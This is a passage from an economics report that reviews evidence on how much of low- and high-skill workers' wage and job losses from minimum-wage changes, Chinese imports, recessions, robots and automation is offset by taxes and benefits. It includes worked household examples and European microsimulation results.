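Dube's measure of income also affects the estimate. Cash income already includes cash welfare, unemployment insurance and Supplemental Security Income, so any fall in these payments reduces the measured income gain instead of counting toward the offset. The estimate leaves out Medicaid. The Census Bureau calculated the tax credits from reported incomes, so that part of the offset reflects the tax rules rather than recorded payments.

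#### Food aid

Reich and West (2015), in *The Effects of Minimum Wages on Food Stamp Enrollment and Expenditures*, studied only SNAP, from 1990 to 2012. They compared states within the same census division and allowed each state its own long-run trend. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage reduced SNAP enrolment by 2.4 to 3.2 percent and spending by 1.9 percent. The spending estimate, an elasticity of −0.190 with a standard error of 0.103, narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

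Reich and West based this estimate on government spending records rather than surveys, in which people often fail to report food aid. They cite research showing that the benefits reported in the survey Dube used came to 73 percent of actual SNAP spending in 1990 and 54 percent in 2007. Dube's estimate of lost food aid may therefore be too low.

Reich and West estimated that a federal minimum wage of $10.10 would have reduced SNAP spending by $4.6 billion a year, about 15 percent of the rise in wages that the Congressional Budget Office expected. These savings of about 15 cents per dollar are smaller than the 24 to 36 cents in benefits that a working SNAP household loses for each extra dollar it earns, because many of the workers who would get a raise do not receive SNAP.

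| Study | Income gain measured | Benefits counted | Offset per dollar gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vergara, derived | Low-skill wages | Income maintenance benefits | 33–53 cents |
| Dube | Cash income, bottom 30% of the distribution | Refundable credits and non-cash aid | about 34 cents |
| Reich and West | All wage gains | SNAP | about 15 cents |

The estimates are closer than they look because about 11 of Dube's 34 cents came from non-cash benefits, which is not far from Reich and West's 15 cents for SNAP. But Dube's 34 cents applies only to families near the bottom of the income distribution. Dube estimates that about 80 percent of the income gains went to the bottom third. If families above that level lost no benefits, the average offset on all the gains would be about 27 cents per dollar.

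Vergara's estimate is harder to reconcile with the evidence on food aid. At Reich and West's elasticity, the minimum-wage increases in Vergara's sample would have reduced SNAP spending by about 2.5 percent. SNAP made up 28 percent of income maintenance benefits in 2024, so at that share the reduction would have lowered the total by only 0.7 percent. For the total to fall by 4 to 5 percent, the other benefits, which include disability payments that depend little on wages, would have had to fall by 5 or 6 percent. Vergara's standard errors are large enough that the true effect could be much smaller, and an offset of around 30 cents in cash and food benefits fits the three studies better than one of around 50.

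### Why a raise may not mirror a loss

Under the written rules, a small pay cut exactly reverses the effect of an equal raise. If worker A's pay rises from $28,800 to $32,000, she loses $1,948 in credits and food aid, and she regains the same amount if her pay falls back. This assumes that she claims her benefits both times and that the rules stay the same.

The symmetry between wage gains and wage losses does not hold when workers lose their jobs. Minimum-wage increases changed pay but left employment roughly unchanged, whereas automation can eliminate jobs. If A loses her $32,000 job for a calendar year, an offset of 47 cents per dollar would imply that her income maintenance benefits rise by about $15,000. Under the actual rules, they rise by only $137 because she loses her tax credits.

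A large pay cut can also reduce a worker's EITC, and a raise can increase it for very poor families. Reich and West cite a 2011 study by Neumark and Wascher that found a higher minimum wage increased EITC payments to families in deep poverty.

A worker who becomes eligible for SNAP after a pay cut also has to apply for it, and she may not know that she qualifies. When a recipient gets a raise, the state reduces her benefit once it learns of her new income, whether or not she does anything. Reich and West estimate that about 70 percent of eligible people take up SNAP and note that the share rises in hard times. Benefits could therefore offset little of a wage loss at first and more of it as people apply. Dube found a similar delay after minimum-wage increases, when the loss of benefits appeared to grow over several years, and suggested that slow changes in take-up could explain it.

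Automation may also affect different workers than minimum-wage increases do. Those increases raise pay at the bottom of the wage scale, where families are most likely to receive means-tested benefits. Suppose software lowers the pay of an office administrator without a degree from $55,000 to $50,000. She is low-skill by Vergara's definition, but if she has no children, she receives neither the EITC nor SNAP before or after the cut. Her offset comes entirely from lower taxes, and Vergara's data are too noisy to measure changes in taxes.

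Whether a minimum-wage increase raises or lowers benefit enrolment can depend on what happens to jobs. Reich and West point out that an increase that put people out of work could raise SNAP enrolment. They also cite a 2005 study by Page, Spetz and Millar, which found that higher minimum wages increased the number of families on cash welfare, although the result varied considerably with the years and assumptions used.

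### Why the increases reveal nothing about graduates' losses

High-skill workers' average pay and employment did not change detectably after minimum-wage increases. Vergara used this result as a check, because if high-skill wages had also risen, the states that raised their minimum wages might simply have had stronger economies.

For the same reason, the 50 increases cannot show how the government absorbs graduates' losses. An offset rate is the change in benefits and taxes divided by the change in wages, which was close to zero for graduates. The flat tax account is therefore no evidence that the Treasury would lose little if graduates' pay fell. Under the tax rules, worker B's $9,000 pay cut reduces her federal income tax by $1,980, but a minimum-wage increase that leaves her salary unchanged cannot test that figure.

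## What happened to benefits and taxes where jobs disappeared

The minimum-wage studies provide little evidence about lost jobs. Economists study how taxes and transfers change when jobs disappear by comparing places that lost many jobs with places that lost few. They have done this for the surge in Chinese imports after 1990, recessions, and the spread of industrial robots.

### Chinese imports, 1990 to 2007

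*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 US commuting zones by their exposure to Chinese competition, measured as the growth in Chinese imports per local worker. Exposure varied because the zones made different goods. A zone full of shoe and luggage factories was far more exposed than one whose factories made goods that China barely exported. A boom in American demand could raise both imports and local wages, so the paper used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the import growth that came from changes within China.

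For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, wage and salary income fell by $549 a year per working-age adult. Transfers rose by $58 a year per resident:

| Programme | Change per resident | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits | +$18.27 | $11.84 |
| Social Security retirement | +$10.00 | $5.45 |
| Social Security disability insurance | +$8.40 | $2.21 |
| SSI, family assistance and SNAP | +$7.20 | $2.35 |
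| Education and training aid | +$3.71 | $1.44 |
| Unemployment insurance | +$3.42 | $2.26 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | +$0.23 | $0.17 |
| **All transfers, including some not listed** | **+$57.73** | **$18.41** |

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, contributed 23 cents. Disability insurance, which is not tied to trade, contributed more than 30 times as much. The estimate for medical benefits is the largest in the table, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

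Transfers offset about 16 percent of the lost wages, by a calculation that is not in the paper. The $549 wage loss is an average over working-age adults, while the $58 in transfers is an average over everyone, including children and pensioners. About 65 percent of Americans were aged 16 to 64 in this period, so $58 per resident is about $89 per working-age adult. Dividing $58 by $549 without this adjustment gives 11 percent, which is too low. The 95 percent interval for the offset is roughly 6 to 26 percent, counting only the standard error on transfers.

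About two-thirds of the lost wages came from lost jobs and the rest from lower pay. As a check on the $549, Autor and colleagues separately calculated that lower employment cost each working-age adult an average of $331 a year and lower weekly pay cost another $156.

About a quarter of the people who lost work were still looking for it, and the rest had left the labour force. About 10 percent of those who lost work went onto disability insurance, according to Autor and colleagues.

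### The same places in 2019

The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that the commuting zones had not recovered by 2019. About 86 percent of the loss in manufacturing employment still showed up as a lower overall employment rate.

The follow-up measures exposure as the growth in Chinese imports relative to the US market for the goods a zone makes, so its dollar figures cannot be compared with those from 2013. Each extra percentage point of exposure per decade lowered personal income per resident by about 2.7 percent between 2000 and 2019. Personal income includes transfers, so this loss remained after benefits rose.

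Transfers rose by $257 a year per resident, with a 95 percent interval of about $14 to $500. Social Security and Medicare accounted for $201 of the increase, or 78 percent. Medicaid and income assistance, which Congress designed for people with low incomes, did not rise detectably.

Autor and colleagues conclude that transfers mainly replaced lost pay by supporting people who had left work. That is probably right for disability insurance, but a 67-year-old can draw a Social Security pension and use Medicare while still working. Migration may also explain part of the increase. The number of residents aged 25 to 39 fell by about 6 percent for each point of exposure, while the number aged 40 to 64 barely changed. When young adults leave, Medicare spending per resident rises even if nobody retires early.

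State policy may partly explain the lack of a Medicaid response. Many of the industries that competed with China were in the Southeast, where several states had not expanded Medicaid by 2019. State policy does not explain why income assistance also did not rise, even though the earlier study found an increase for 1990 to 2007.

### Recessions

The recession evidence covers job losses from many causes and gives a similar offset. Hershbein and Stuart, who compared 359 metropolitan areas after five recessions, divided the rise in each type of transfer by the fall in earnings. The table shows the results in cents per dollar of lost earnings:

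| | 1–3 years after the recession | 4–6 years | 7–9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security retirement | 4.4 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Medicare | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Income maintenance benefits | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| – of which SNAP | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Medicaid and similar aid | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Social Security disability insurance | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment insurance | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **All transfers** | **12.0** | **13.9** | **16.2** |

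Unemployment insurance made the largest contribution at first but faded so quickly that it averaged about 1 cent over the first three years. Earnings recovered much more slowly. In an area that lost 5 percent more of its jobs than others, earnings per resident were 5.1 percent lower in the first three years and still 4.8 percent lower after seven to nine years.

The extra transfers are small relative to the lost pay but large in total. A median-sized metropolitan area, with about 265,000 residents, received $630 million more in transfers over ten years if its job losses were 5 percent greater. That is about $240 per resident per year, and most of it was federal money.

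Earnings in this study include employers' contributions to health insurance, which avoids one of the errors in an offset based only on wages. But the data record earnings where people work and transfers where they live, so commuting between areas can distort the ratio.

Hershbein and Stuart estimate that the changing age of the population explains up to 60 percent of the long-run rise in transfers but less than 20 percent of the fall in earnings. With the effect of age removed from both, transfers offset roughly 6 to 8 cents of each dollar of lost earnings. After the two most recent recessions they studied, the population of harder-hit areas fell because fewer people moved in, not because more moved out.

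Studies that follow people can also find different effects than studies that follow places. Hershbein and Stuart found a significant rise in disability payments in harder-hit areas. They cite a 2019 study by Yagan that followed individuals through the 2007–09 recession and found no significant effect on their chance of receiving disability insurance. Part of the rise in an area's payments may therefore come from changes in who lives there.

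#### Why the minimum-wage offset was so much larger

Income maintenance benefits offset about 2 cents of each dollar of lost pay here, compared with the 33 to 53 cents implied by Vergara's minimum-wage estimates. Sampling error cannot explain most of that difference. Minimum-wage increases mostly affect low-paid workers, but in a recession engineers and well-paid factory workers also lose pay, and their families often have too much income or savings to qualify for benefits.

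The EITC also replaced little of the lost earnings, only about a quarter of a cent per dollar across the metropolitan areas. This is probably because some families gained credits when their pay fell, while others lost them when they lost their jobs.

### Workers with and without degrees

Job losses from Chinese imports fell mostly on people with less education. For each $1,000 of exposure, the employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points among adults with no education beyond high school and by 0.42 points among those with at least some college, according to Autor and colleagues. Their college group is broader than the high-skill group used elsewhere, which includes only people with a degree. Both groups lost manufacturing jobs at about the same rate, but the less educated also lost jobs outside manufacturing, perhaps because local shops, builders and transport firms had fewer customers.

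Pay fell by similar percentages in the two groups, about 0.8 percent. The difference between them was therefore mainly in lost jobs.

Notowidigdo (2020), in *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, also found similar wage losses among workers with and without a college degree. The study covers 215 metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2000. Notowidigdo predicted the change in each area's demand for workers from its mix of industries and how those industries fared nationally. A 1 percent fall in demand lowered wages, adjusted for people leaving the labour force, by about 0.5 percent for both groups.

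The same 1 percent fall raised spending on food stamps and other income maintenance by 2.4 percent. This spending averaged $652 per adult without a degree, in the dollars of the time, so the increase was about $16.

That estimate combines areas where demand rose with areas where it fell. Where demand had fallen substantially, a further 1 percent fall raised spending by only 0.9 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Where demand had grown, a further 1 percent rise cut spending by 3.9 percent. The difference is not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that benefits shrink more readily when demand rises than they grow when it falls. This could be because some people who qualify for benefits don't claim them.

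Transfers can also influence who stays in an area. Workers without degrees are less likely than graduates to leave after a fall in demand. In Notowidigdo's estimated model of wages, housing and transfers, low-skill workers stayed mainly because means-tested benefits offset more of their loss. The usual explanation is that moving is harder for them, but moving costs in the model were similar for both groups. Cheaper housing also helped, although homeowners would have lost wealth too.

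An area's level of education matters as well as the worker's own. Autor and colleagues describe two places in North Carolina that faced heavy Chinese competition. In North Hickory, 43 percent of working-age people had manufacturing jobs in 2000 and about 16 percent had a bachelor's degree. In Raleigh-Cary, 17 percent worked in manufacturing and 34 percent had degrees. Nationally, the lasting falls in overall employment were mostly in places with relatively few graduates, like North Hickory.

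None of these studies reports separate benefit totals for graduates and non-graduates. Autor and colleagues thought most new disability recipients probably had no college education, but the local disability records don't show recipients' education.

### What happened to taxes

The trade and recession studies measure transfers but not the fall in federal taxes, so their 16 percent is only part of the offset. Tax rules give a rough idea of the rest. At a payroll tax rate of 7.65 percent, an employee who lost $549 in wages would have paid $42 less in tax, almost half the $89 in transfers.

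The fall in income tax is harder to estimate. Applying the average rates from the 2020 household survey, 5 percent for households without a graduate and 13 percent for those with one, gives another $27 to $71:

| Per working-age adult, for each $1,000 of import exposure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost wages | $549 |
| Rise in transfers | $89 |
| Fall in employee payroll tax | $42 |
| Fall in federal income tax | $27–$71 |
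| **Total offset** | **$158–$202, or 29–37%** |

The wage and transfer figures come from observed changes, while the tax figures are illustrative but show that ignoring taxes could understate the offset by almost half. The government also loses the employer's $42 in payroll tax, bringing the total cost to the public budget to about $200 to $245.

#### State and local budgets

Direct evidence on public revenue exists for state and local governments. Spreen, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Industrial automation and local public goods*, found that both revenue and spending per resident fell significantly for governments more exposed to automation. Most of the spending cuts were to schools, mainly because schools received less money from their state. Pupils' test scores also fell in more exposed places.

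Trade had a similar effect on local revenue. Autor and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Feler and Senses, which found that house values and property tax revenue fell in areas that faced more Chinese competition.

The offset rate does not capture these losses well. A laid-off worker's lower state tax bill offsets part of her lost wages. If the state then cuts school funding to balance its budget, her children and her neighbours' children bear some of the loss. The federal government can borrow in a downturn, so it doesn't have to pass on its losses so soon.

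### Robots and disability insurance

Disability payments rose where Chinese imports destroyed jobs, but fewer people applied for them in places that adopted industrial robots, according to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, El Cheikh Taha and colleagues, 2026).

They studied 557 commuting zones between 2004 and 2016 using confidential application records. Robot purchases in a zone could depend on local conditions that also affect disability, so they predicted each zone's robot exposure from its 1970 industry mix and the earlier spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced applications by about 8 a year per 100,000 working-age residents. Among people aged 55 to 64, the reduction was about 13 per 100,000.

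Exposure rose by 2.32 robots per 1,000 workers in the average zone, which implies about 35,000 fewer applications a year across all zones. Altindag and colleagues value each application at $97,600 in expected disability and Medicare costs, based on earlier research in which about 42 percent of extra applications succeeded. One year's drop in applications would then save $3.4 billion over the applicants' lifetimes, with a 95 percent interval of $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion.

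The $3.4 billion is an estimate, not a measured fall in spending. Nobody knows how many of the missing applications would have succeeded. If the people who stopped applying had weaker claims, the saving would be smaller.

#### Why robots and imports might have opposite effects

Altindag and colleagues suggest that robots take over heavy and dangerous tasks, so fewer workers are injured and older workers can stay in their jobs longer. Earlier research they cite found fewer workplace injuries where firms adopted robots. Their own data also fit this explanation. Employment did not fall overall in zones with more robots, and each additional robot per 1,000 workers raised the employment rate of people aged 55 to 64 by about 0.28 percentage points.

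This could explain the contrast with trade. When imports close a furniture factory, a worker with a bad back loses a job she could still do and may not find another. If the factory stays open and a robot does the lifting, she may be able to keep working.

The evidence comes mostly from car manufacturing, which installed 81 percent of new US industrial robots between 2004 and 2016. So although the data cover 19 industries, the estimate rests on the equivalent of about two independent industry shocks, and it could reflect something else that happened in car-making areas. Altindag and colleagues tested for this by controlling for changes in car employment and allowing areas with more car manufacturing to follow a different trend. Neither changed the estimate much. A different measure of automation, based on the share of routine jobs in each area, also pointed to fewer applications.

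The timing of the result is a bigger limitation. Robots did not reduce disability applications in periods ending in 2013, but did in periods ending in 2015 or later. Employment in robot-exposed zones fell early in the study and rose later, so the reduction came when these areas were gaining jobs. The result does not show that automation reduces disability costs when it puts people out of work.

### Unemployment insurance and wages after automation

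Benefits can also change the size of the wage loss. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation*, Brollo (2024) studied robots in US commuting zones from 2000 to 2007, before disability applications fell. One additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by about 0.6 percentage points and hourly wages by about 0.8 percent.

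Brollo then divided states by the generosity of their unemployment insurance in 2000, measured as the maximum weekly payment multiplied by the maximum number of weeks. Wages fell about two-thirds less in states above the median than in the other states. Workers without degrees accounted for most of this difference. Employment fell by about the same amount in both groups of states.

Brollo's explanation is that better benefits give laid-off workers time to find a job that suits their skills. A worker whose payments stop after 12 weeks may have to accept the first offer, even if it pays badly. If this is right, the usual offset rate understates the value of unemployment insurance, because it includes the payments but not the wages they help preserve.

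Other state policies could explain some of the same pattern. Brollo argues that any such policy would have to protect wages without affecting employment, and Vergara found that state minimum wages do this. States with generous unemployment insurance may also set higher minimum wages. Brollo also finds that robots raised the poverty rate slightly, by 0.3 percentage points per additional robot, but not in states with more generous family assistance. So few families receive this assistance that its apparent effect may partly reflect other differences between states.

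### What comparisons between places leave out

A comparison of places cannot detect an effect that is the same everywhere. In a simplified form, these studies assume:

**change in a place = national effect + (local effect × the place's exposure)**

The comparison between places estimates the local effect of Chinese imports. It misses any national effect on wages and jobs because every place shares it. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

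Comparing regions can distort the offset rate as well as the total loss. Suppose a shock lowers wages by $200 per person everywhere and by another $300 on average because of local exposure. Transfers rise by $10 everywhere and by another $48 because of local exposure. The regional comparison gives an offset rate of 48 ÷ 300, or 16 percent, but the true national rate is 58 ÷ 500, or about 12 percent. The two rates would be equal only if transfers offset the same share of the nationwide and local losses.

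Migration can also bias the comparison. If a laid-off worker moves from Hickory to Houston and applies for SNAP there, her benefits count towards Houston's total, so the difference between the two places understates how much benefits rose because of her lost job. If she finds work in Houston instead, Hickory's total still excludes her, and Hickory may look older and poorer than if she had stayed.

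Researchers disagree about how far local shocks spread. Autor and colleagues found little evidence that Chinese competition in one zone affected employment in nearby zones. *Contrasting the Local and National Demographic Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* uses millions of job changes to simulate what happens when an area gains jobs. In the short run, workers within 10 miles receive only 6.6 percent of the national employment gain, and at least 62 percent goes to workers from other states. Because the simulation covers job gains, its results don't directly contradict the trade evidence on losses. But if job losses spread similarly, regional comparisons could miss much of their effect.

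#### Why AI could be harder to study this way

Industrial robots are unusually easy to study by region because they are spread so unevenly. Half of US regions have almost none, according to Axios' *The Midwest is America's robot capital* (2023), which reports on a survey of about 35,000 manufacturers. Robots cluster partly because factories need specialist firms nearby to install them.

An insurance company can give the same AI software to its staff in every state on the same day, without local installers. Office jobs are more common in some cities than others, so the effects would still vary from place to place, but probably less than those of robots or Chinese imports. More of the loss would then be shared by all regions, and comparisons between regions cannot measure that part.

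Transfers would also probably rise less than these studies found if the loss were spread across the country. Hickory's population can become older when young people move away, but moves within the United States don't change the age of the national population. For a national shock, the offset from transfers may therefore be closer to the 6 to 8 percent that remains after adjusting for age than to the full 16 percent.

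Some benefit rules also respond less to national job losses than to local ones. For example, the exemption from the Medicaid work requirement for counties with high unemployment depends partly on the national unemployment rate. A county where unemployment rises from 4 to 7 percent qualifies if the national rate stays at 4 percent, but not if the national rate also rises to 7 percent.

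## How much of a loss low- and high-skill households are spared

Comparisons between places estimate how much of a loss taxes and transfers offset across a whole region. They can't show whether low-skill households recover more of their losses than high-skill ones, because the accounts they use don't record education. Calculations for individual households can show this, as can surveys and tax records that follow the same people before and after a loss.

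### The combined result for workers A and B

The table adds up the cash, tax and medical lines for both workers. It assumes both have employer insurance, which they keep after the pay cut and lose after a layoff.

| Over one year | A, pay cut | A, no work | B, pay cut | B, no work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | $3,200 | $32,000 | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| Rise in cash and food benefits | $1,948 | $8,137 | $0 | $16,518 |
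| Fall in taxes | $245 | $2,448 | $2,669 | $17,855 |
| **Offset without medical benefits** | **69%** | **33%** | **30%** | **38%** |
| Rise in medical benefits, at government cost | $0 | $7,000 | $0 | $6,936 |
| **Offset with medical benefits** | **69%** | **55%** | **30%** | **46%** |

After a pay cut, A recovers more than twice as much of each lost dollar as B. After a layoff, B recovers slightly more than A if only cash benefits and taxes are counted.

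SNAP makes up just over half of what A recovers after the pay cut, and her two tax credits make up about a third. After the layoff, the largest part is unemployment insurance. What B recovers comes entirely from lower taxes after the pay cut, and mostly from lower taxes and unemployment insurance after the layoff.

Medical benefits add 22 percentage points to A's job-loss offset and 8 to B's, because the coverage costs the government about the same for each but A's lost wage is much smaller. Valuing the coverage as Medicaid recipients in Oregon valued theirs would give offsets of 37 to 44 percent for A and 40 to 42 percent for B, so it is unclear which of them a layoff hurts less per dollar of lost wages. The offsets are also close, at 44 percent for A and 42 percent for B, if the coverage is valued at its cost to the government and an $8,000 employer contribution to the health plan is counted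 as part of the loss.

If A buys her own insurance on the marketplace, the $3,200 pay cut moves her onto Medicaid and the offset reaches 105 percent. She no longer pays premiums, so she ends up about $350 a year better off than before the cut. If she loses her job instead, the offset is only 37 percent, because Medicaid mostly replaces a premium credit the government was already paying.

A household can have a high offset rate and still see its living standards fall steeply. Before the layoff, A had about $35,500 a year after taxes, credits and food aid, and B had about $72,100. In the year without work, A has about $14,100 and B about $16,500. A keeps 40 percent of her former income and B keeps 23 percent, even though B's offset rate, before medical benefits, is higher. Much of B's offset is tax she no longer owes, which doesn't give her money to spend.

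### Family, state and the date of the layoff

Small changes in the workers' circumstances move these results a good deal. The next table leaves out medical benefits.

| | Pay cut | Year without work |
|---|---|---|
| A, as above | 69% | 33% |
| A, in a state with the federal SNAP income limit | 33% | 38% |
| A, same state, without a child | 20% | about 40% |
| A, with Florida's 2025 unemployment insurance | 69% | 20% |
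| A, laid off on 1 July for a year | – | 57% |
| B, as above | 30% | 38% |
| B, married to someone who also earns $90,000 | 30% | 40% |
| B, with Florida's 2025 unemployment insurance | 30% | 25% |
| B, laid off on 1 July for a year | – | 41% |

Taxes and transfers offset between 20 and 69 percent of a pay cut for A, depending on the state. For B, they offset 30 percent in every state, because federal income and payroll taxes are the same nationwide.

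Having a child helps A when her employer cuts her pay but slightly lowers her offset when she loses her job. This is because a childless worker earning $32,000 has no EITC to lose, and she no longer owes the income tax she paid on her wage.

The date of the layoff can change which worker recovers more. A recovers less than B if both are out of work from January to December, but much more than B if both are out from July to June, because A then keeps her tax credits.

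### Americans who lost their jobs

East and Simon (2020), in *How Well Insured are Job Losers?*, measured the income Americans received after a layoff. They used 1996 to 2013 data from a government survey that questioned each household repeatedly over three to four years. Their sample is household heads and their partners, aged 24 to 55, who lost a job through no fault of their own after at least a year in it. They compared each person's income with what that person received three to four months before the job ended.

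Monthly earnings fell by 50 to 68 percent in the first six months. They were still down 39 percent after a year and 34 percent after two. Unemployment insurance provided an average of $562 a month (in 2015 dollars) just after the layoff, including people who received none. SNAP, the next largest programme, provided $13.

Public benefits replaced about a quarter of lost earnings on average. East and Simon divided workers by household income before the layoff, which is not the same as dividing them by education but is fairly close to the contrast between A and B:

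| Household income before the layoff | Share of lost earnings replaced |
|---|---|
| Below the poverty line | 20% |
| One to five times the poverty line | 27–29% |
| More than five times the poverty line | falling as income rises |

A's income is about one and a half times the poverty line, and B's is more than five times. The study counts no taxes, so its results should be compared with A's and B's cash benefits alone, which replaced 25 percent of A's pay and 18 percent of B's. The survey results therefore agree quite well with the written rules, and in both, benefits replace a larger share of pay for households in the middle than for those at the top.

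The poorest workers do worse than A mainly because fewer of them have earned enough to qualify for unemployment insurance. The program also excluded the self-employed in these years. Workers from households below the poverty line were 9.4 percentage points less likely to qualify than those just above it. Means-tested benefits did not make up for this. Even among workers from households below twice the poverty line, SNAP rose by only $23 to $30 a month, and the EITC by no more than about $116 a year.

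These shares are probably too low, because people often leave out benefits when they answer surveys. When East and Simon scaled the answers up to match government records, the average share replaced rose from 25 to about 40 percent. The pattern across incomes stayed the same, but the correction assumes that rich and poor households leave out benefits equally often.

Health coverage followed a different pattern. The chance that a laid-off worker had private insurance fell by 17 percentage points, and public insurance offset only about 2 of those points. Children fared better because public programmes replaced their lost private coverage within six months. Adults with household incomes of two to four times the poverty line were the most likely to end up uninsured. These results predate the Affordable Care Act, so we can infer little from them about A in a state that has since expanded Medicaid.

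Other research on job losers reports a much larger cushion. According to Equitable Growth's *The importance of unemployment benefits for protecting against income drops*, Rothstein and Valletta found that household income fell by about half after a job loss and that unemployment benefits replaced about half of what was lost. But they studied people drawing benefits during recessions, when Congress had extended them, whereas East and Simon's average includes job losers who never received any.

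The same extensions probably helped limit low-paid men's losses in the 2007–09 recession. Winship's study for the Economic Innovation Group found that transfers reduced the after-tax loss of the lowest-earning fifth of men from 14 percent to 6 percent. The 6 percent figure counts Medicaid but leaves out men who earned nothing all year.

### The same shock in the United States and Europe

Microsimulation can apply the same loss to every household in a country and then calculate each household's taxes and benefits under the country's rules. Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2009), in *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis*, did this for 19 European countries with EUROMOD, a computer model of European tax and benefit rules, and for the United States with TAXSIM, a model of American income taxes. They used the rules in force before 2008 so that emergency measures would not count as automatic responses.

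They tried two shocks. One cut every household's income before taxes and benefits by 5 percent, including income from savings and businesses. The other raised the unemployment rate by 5 percentage points, by giving more weight in the sample to people who were already unemployed and less to similar people with jobs. Their measure is the offset rate without medical benefits:

| Share of the loss absorbed | 5 percent income cut | Rise in unemployment |
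|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 56% | 71% |
| Germany | 48% | 65% |
| Sweden | 42% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 44% |
| Spain | 28% | 28% |
| Estonia | 25% | 17% |
| **All 19 European countries** | **38%** | **48%** |
| **United States** | **32%** | **34%** |

The final version, *Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012), lowers the 48 percent figure to 47 percent and leaves the other averages unchanged.

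The American system comes much closer to the European average in absorbing pay cuts than in absorbing losses from unemployment. When pay was cut, American income taxes absorbed more of the loss than European income taxes did on average. The larger gap for unemployment comes from benefits, which absorb 19 percent of the loss in Europe and 7 percent in the United States. In Estonia and Poland, benefits made the loss from unemployment slightly worse, because most benefits went only to people with jobs. A's tax credits would also add to her loss if she lost her job.

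The American figure for the income cut, 32 percent, is close to B's 30 percent and far below A's 69 percent, as expected for a national average, because well-paid people account for more of the lost dollars. If equal numbers of workers like A and B each took a 10 percent pay cut, the combined offset would be 40 percent, still closer to B's rate than to A's. A national offset rate therefore describes the effect on the public budget better than the effect on low-skill households.

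### European workers and automation

Unlike those two studies, *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) is about automation. It followed Dutch workers whose employers automated between 2000 and 2016. Firms in the Netherlands report what they pay outside specialists for automation, which includes warehouse systems, self-service checkouts and automated customer service as well as robots. Of 35,567 firms, 10,422 had at least one year in which this spending, as a share of costs, was at least three times its usual level. The study used differences in the timing of these spikes to estimate what happened to workers who had been with the firm for at least three years.

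Over the next five years these workers lost a total of 10 percent of one year's earnings, or 9 percent in the published version by Bessen and colleagues. This is an average over everyone at the firm, and most of the loss came from people who left and spent time out of work. Daily pay did not fall detectably. Benefits made up only part of the loss, even though the country's benefits are generous, and more of the older workers retired early.

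Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) found that the losses were larger for older workers and those with a middle level of education, and were not concentrated among the least educated. Investment in ordinary computers caused no such losses. If automation mostly removes jobs rather than lowering pay, as it did in these firms, the job-loss columns for A and B are more relevant.

#### Fourteen countries and their robots

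Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues (2023) combined both methods in *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe*. They estimated how industrial robots changed wages and employment in 14 countries between 2006 and 2018, then ran those changes through EUROMOD to see how much of them reached household incomes.

The study divided each country's workers into 30 groups by sex, age and education. A group was highly exposed if it did a lot of routine work in industries where the number of robots had grown faster than output. A country's firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect wages, so the study predicted exposure from the spread of robots in five other countries: Austria, Denmark, Finland, Slovenia and the United Kingdom.

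When one group's exposure was one standard deviation higher than another's, its hourly wages fell by about 4 percent relative to the other group's. Its employment rate fell by about 2 percentage points, though that estimate is only weakly significant. In Belgium, Czechia, Germany, Hungary and Poland, robots reduced wages at the bottom of the scale by more than 5 percent, about twice as much as at the top.

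To find the effect on households, Doorley and colleagues took the incomes of 2018 and removed the estimated effects of robots. They raised wages back to where they would have been and gave more weight to people with jobs. EUROMOD then recalculated everyone's taxes and benefits. They summed up each version with the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it:

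**effect of robots = Gini of actual incomes − Gini of incomes without the robot effects**

Germany, which has adopted more robots than any other country in Europe, shows how the effect changed from one stage to the next:

| Germany | Change due to robots, as a share of the 2018 Gini index |
|---|---|
| Individual income before taxes and benefits | +2.5% |
| Household income before taxes and benefits | +3.7% |
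| – effect of taxes alone | −0.2% |
| – effect of benefits alone | −3.9% |
| Household income after taxes and benefits | −0.1% |

(The study simulated taxes and benefits separately, so their effects don't add up exactly to the last line.)

In Germany and the rest of Western Europe, partners' earnings made the shock slightly more unequal instead of cushioning it. One likely reason is that people in routine jobs often live with others in routine jobs, so both partners' pay can fall at once. Pooling incomes tended to help less where such couples were more common, but this pattern comes from only 14 countries and is no more than suggestive. In most of Eastern Europe, pooling made little difference.

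Benefits absorbed most of the rise in inequality from robots, and taxes absorbed very little. The effect of benefits was 6.0 percent of the Gini index in Czechia and 4.0 percent in Slovakia, but smaller elsewhere in Eastern Europe. After taxes and benefits, the total effect of robots ranged from −1.2 percent of the index in Czechia to +1.5 percent in Slovakia. Over the same years, other factors changed inequality by more than 10 percent in several of the 14 countries.

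The Gini index measures inequality, so it would not change if every household lost a tenth of its income. Falling wages can even reduce inequality, because they bring workers closer to people who live on pensions or benefits. Doorley and colleagues found this in most of the countries, while job losses pushed inequality up and roughly cancelled it out. Their measure of income after benefits includes public pensions, so some of the cushioning they attribute to benefits must come from pensioners whose incomes stayed the same, and not from new payments to workers who lost pay. Their results therefore don't show that European governments replaced nearly all the income workers lost to robots.

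The simulation also leaves out profits, which automation may raise, and any change in how people behave. The 2006 tax and benefit rules, adjusted for inflation, would have cushioned the robot shock noticeably more than the 2018 rules did in Romania, Slovakia and Belgium, and less in Germany.

### Why calculated offsets are too high

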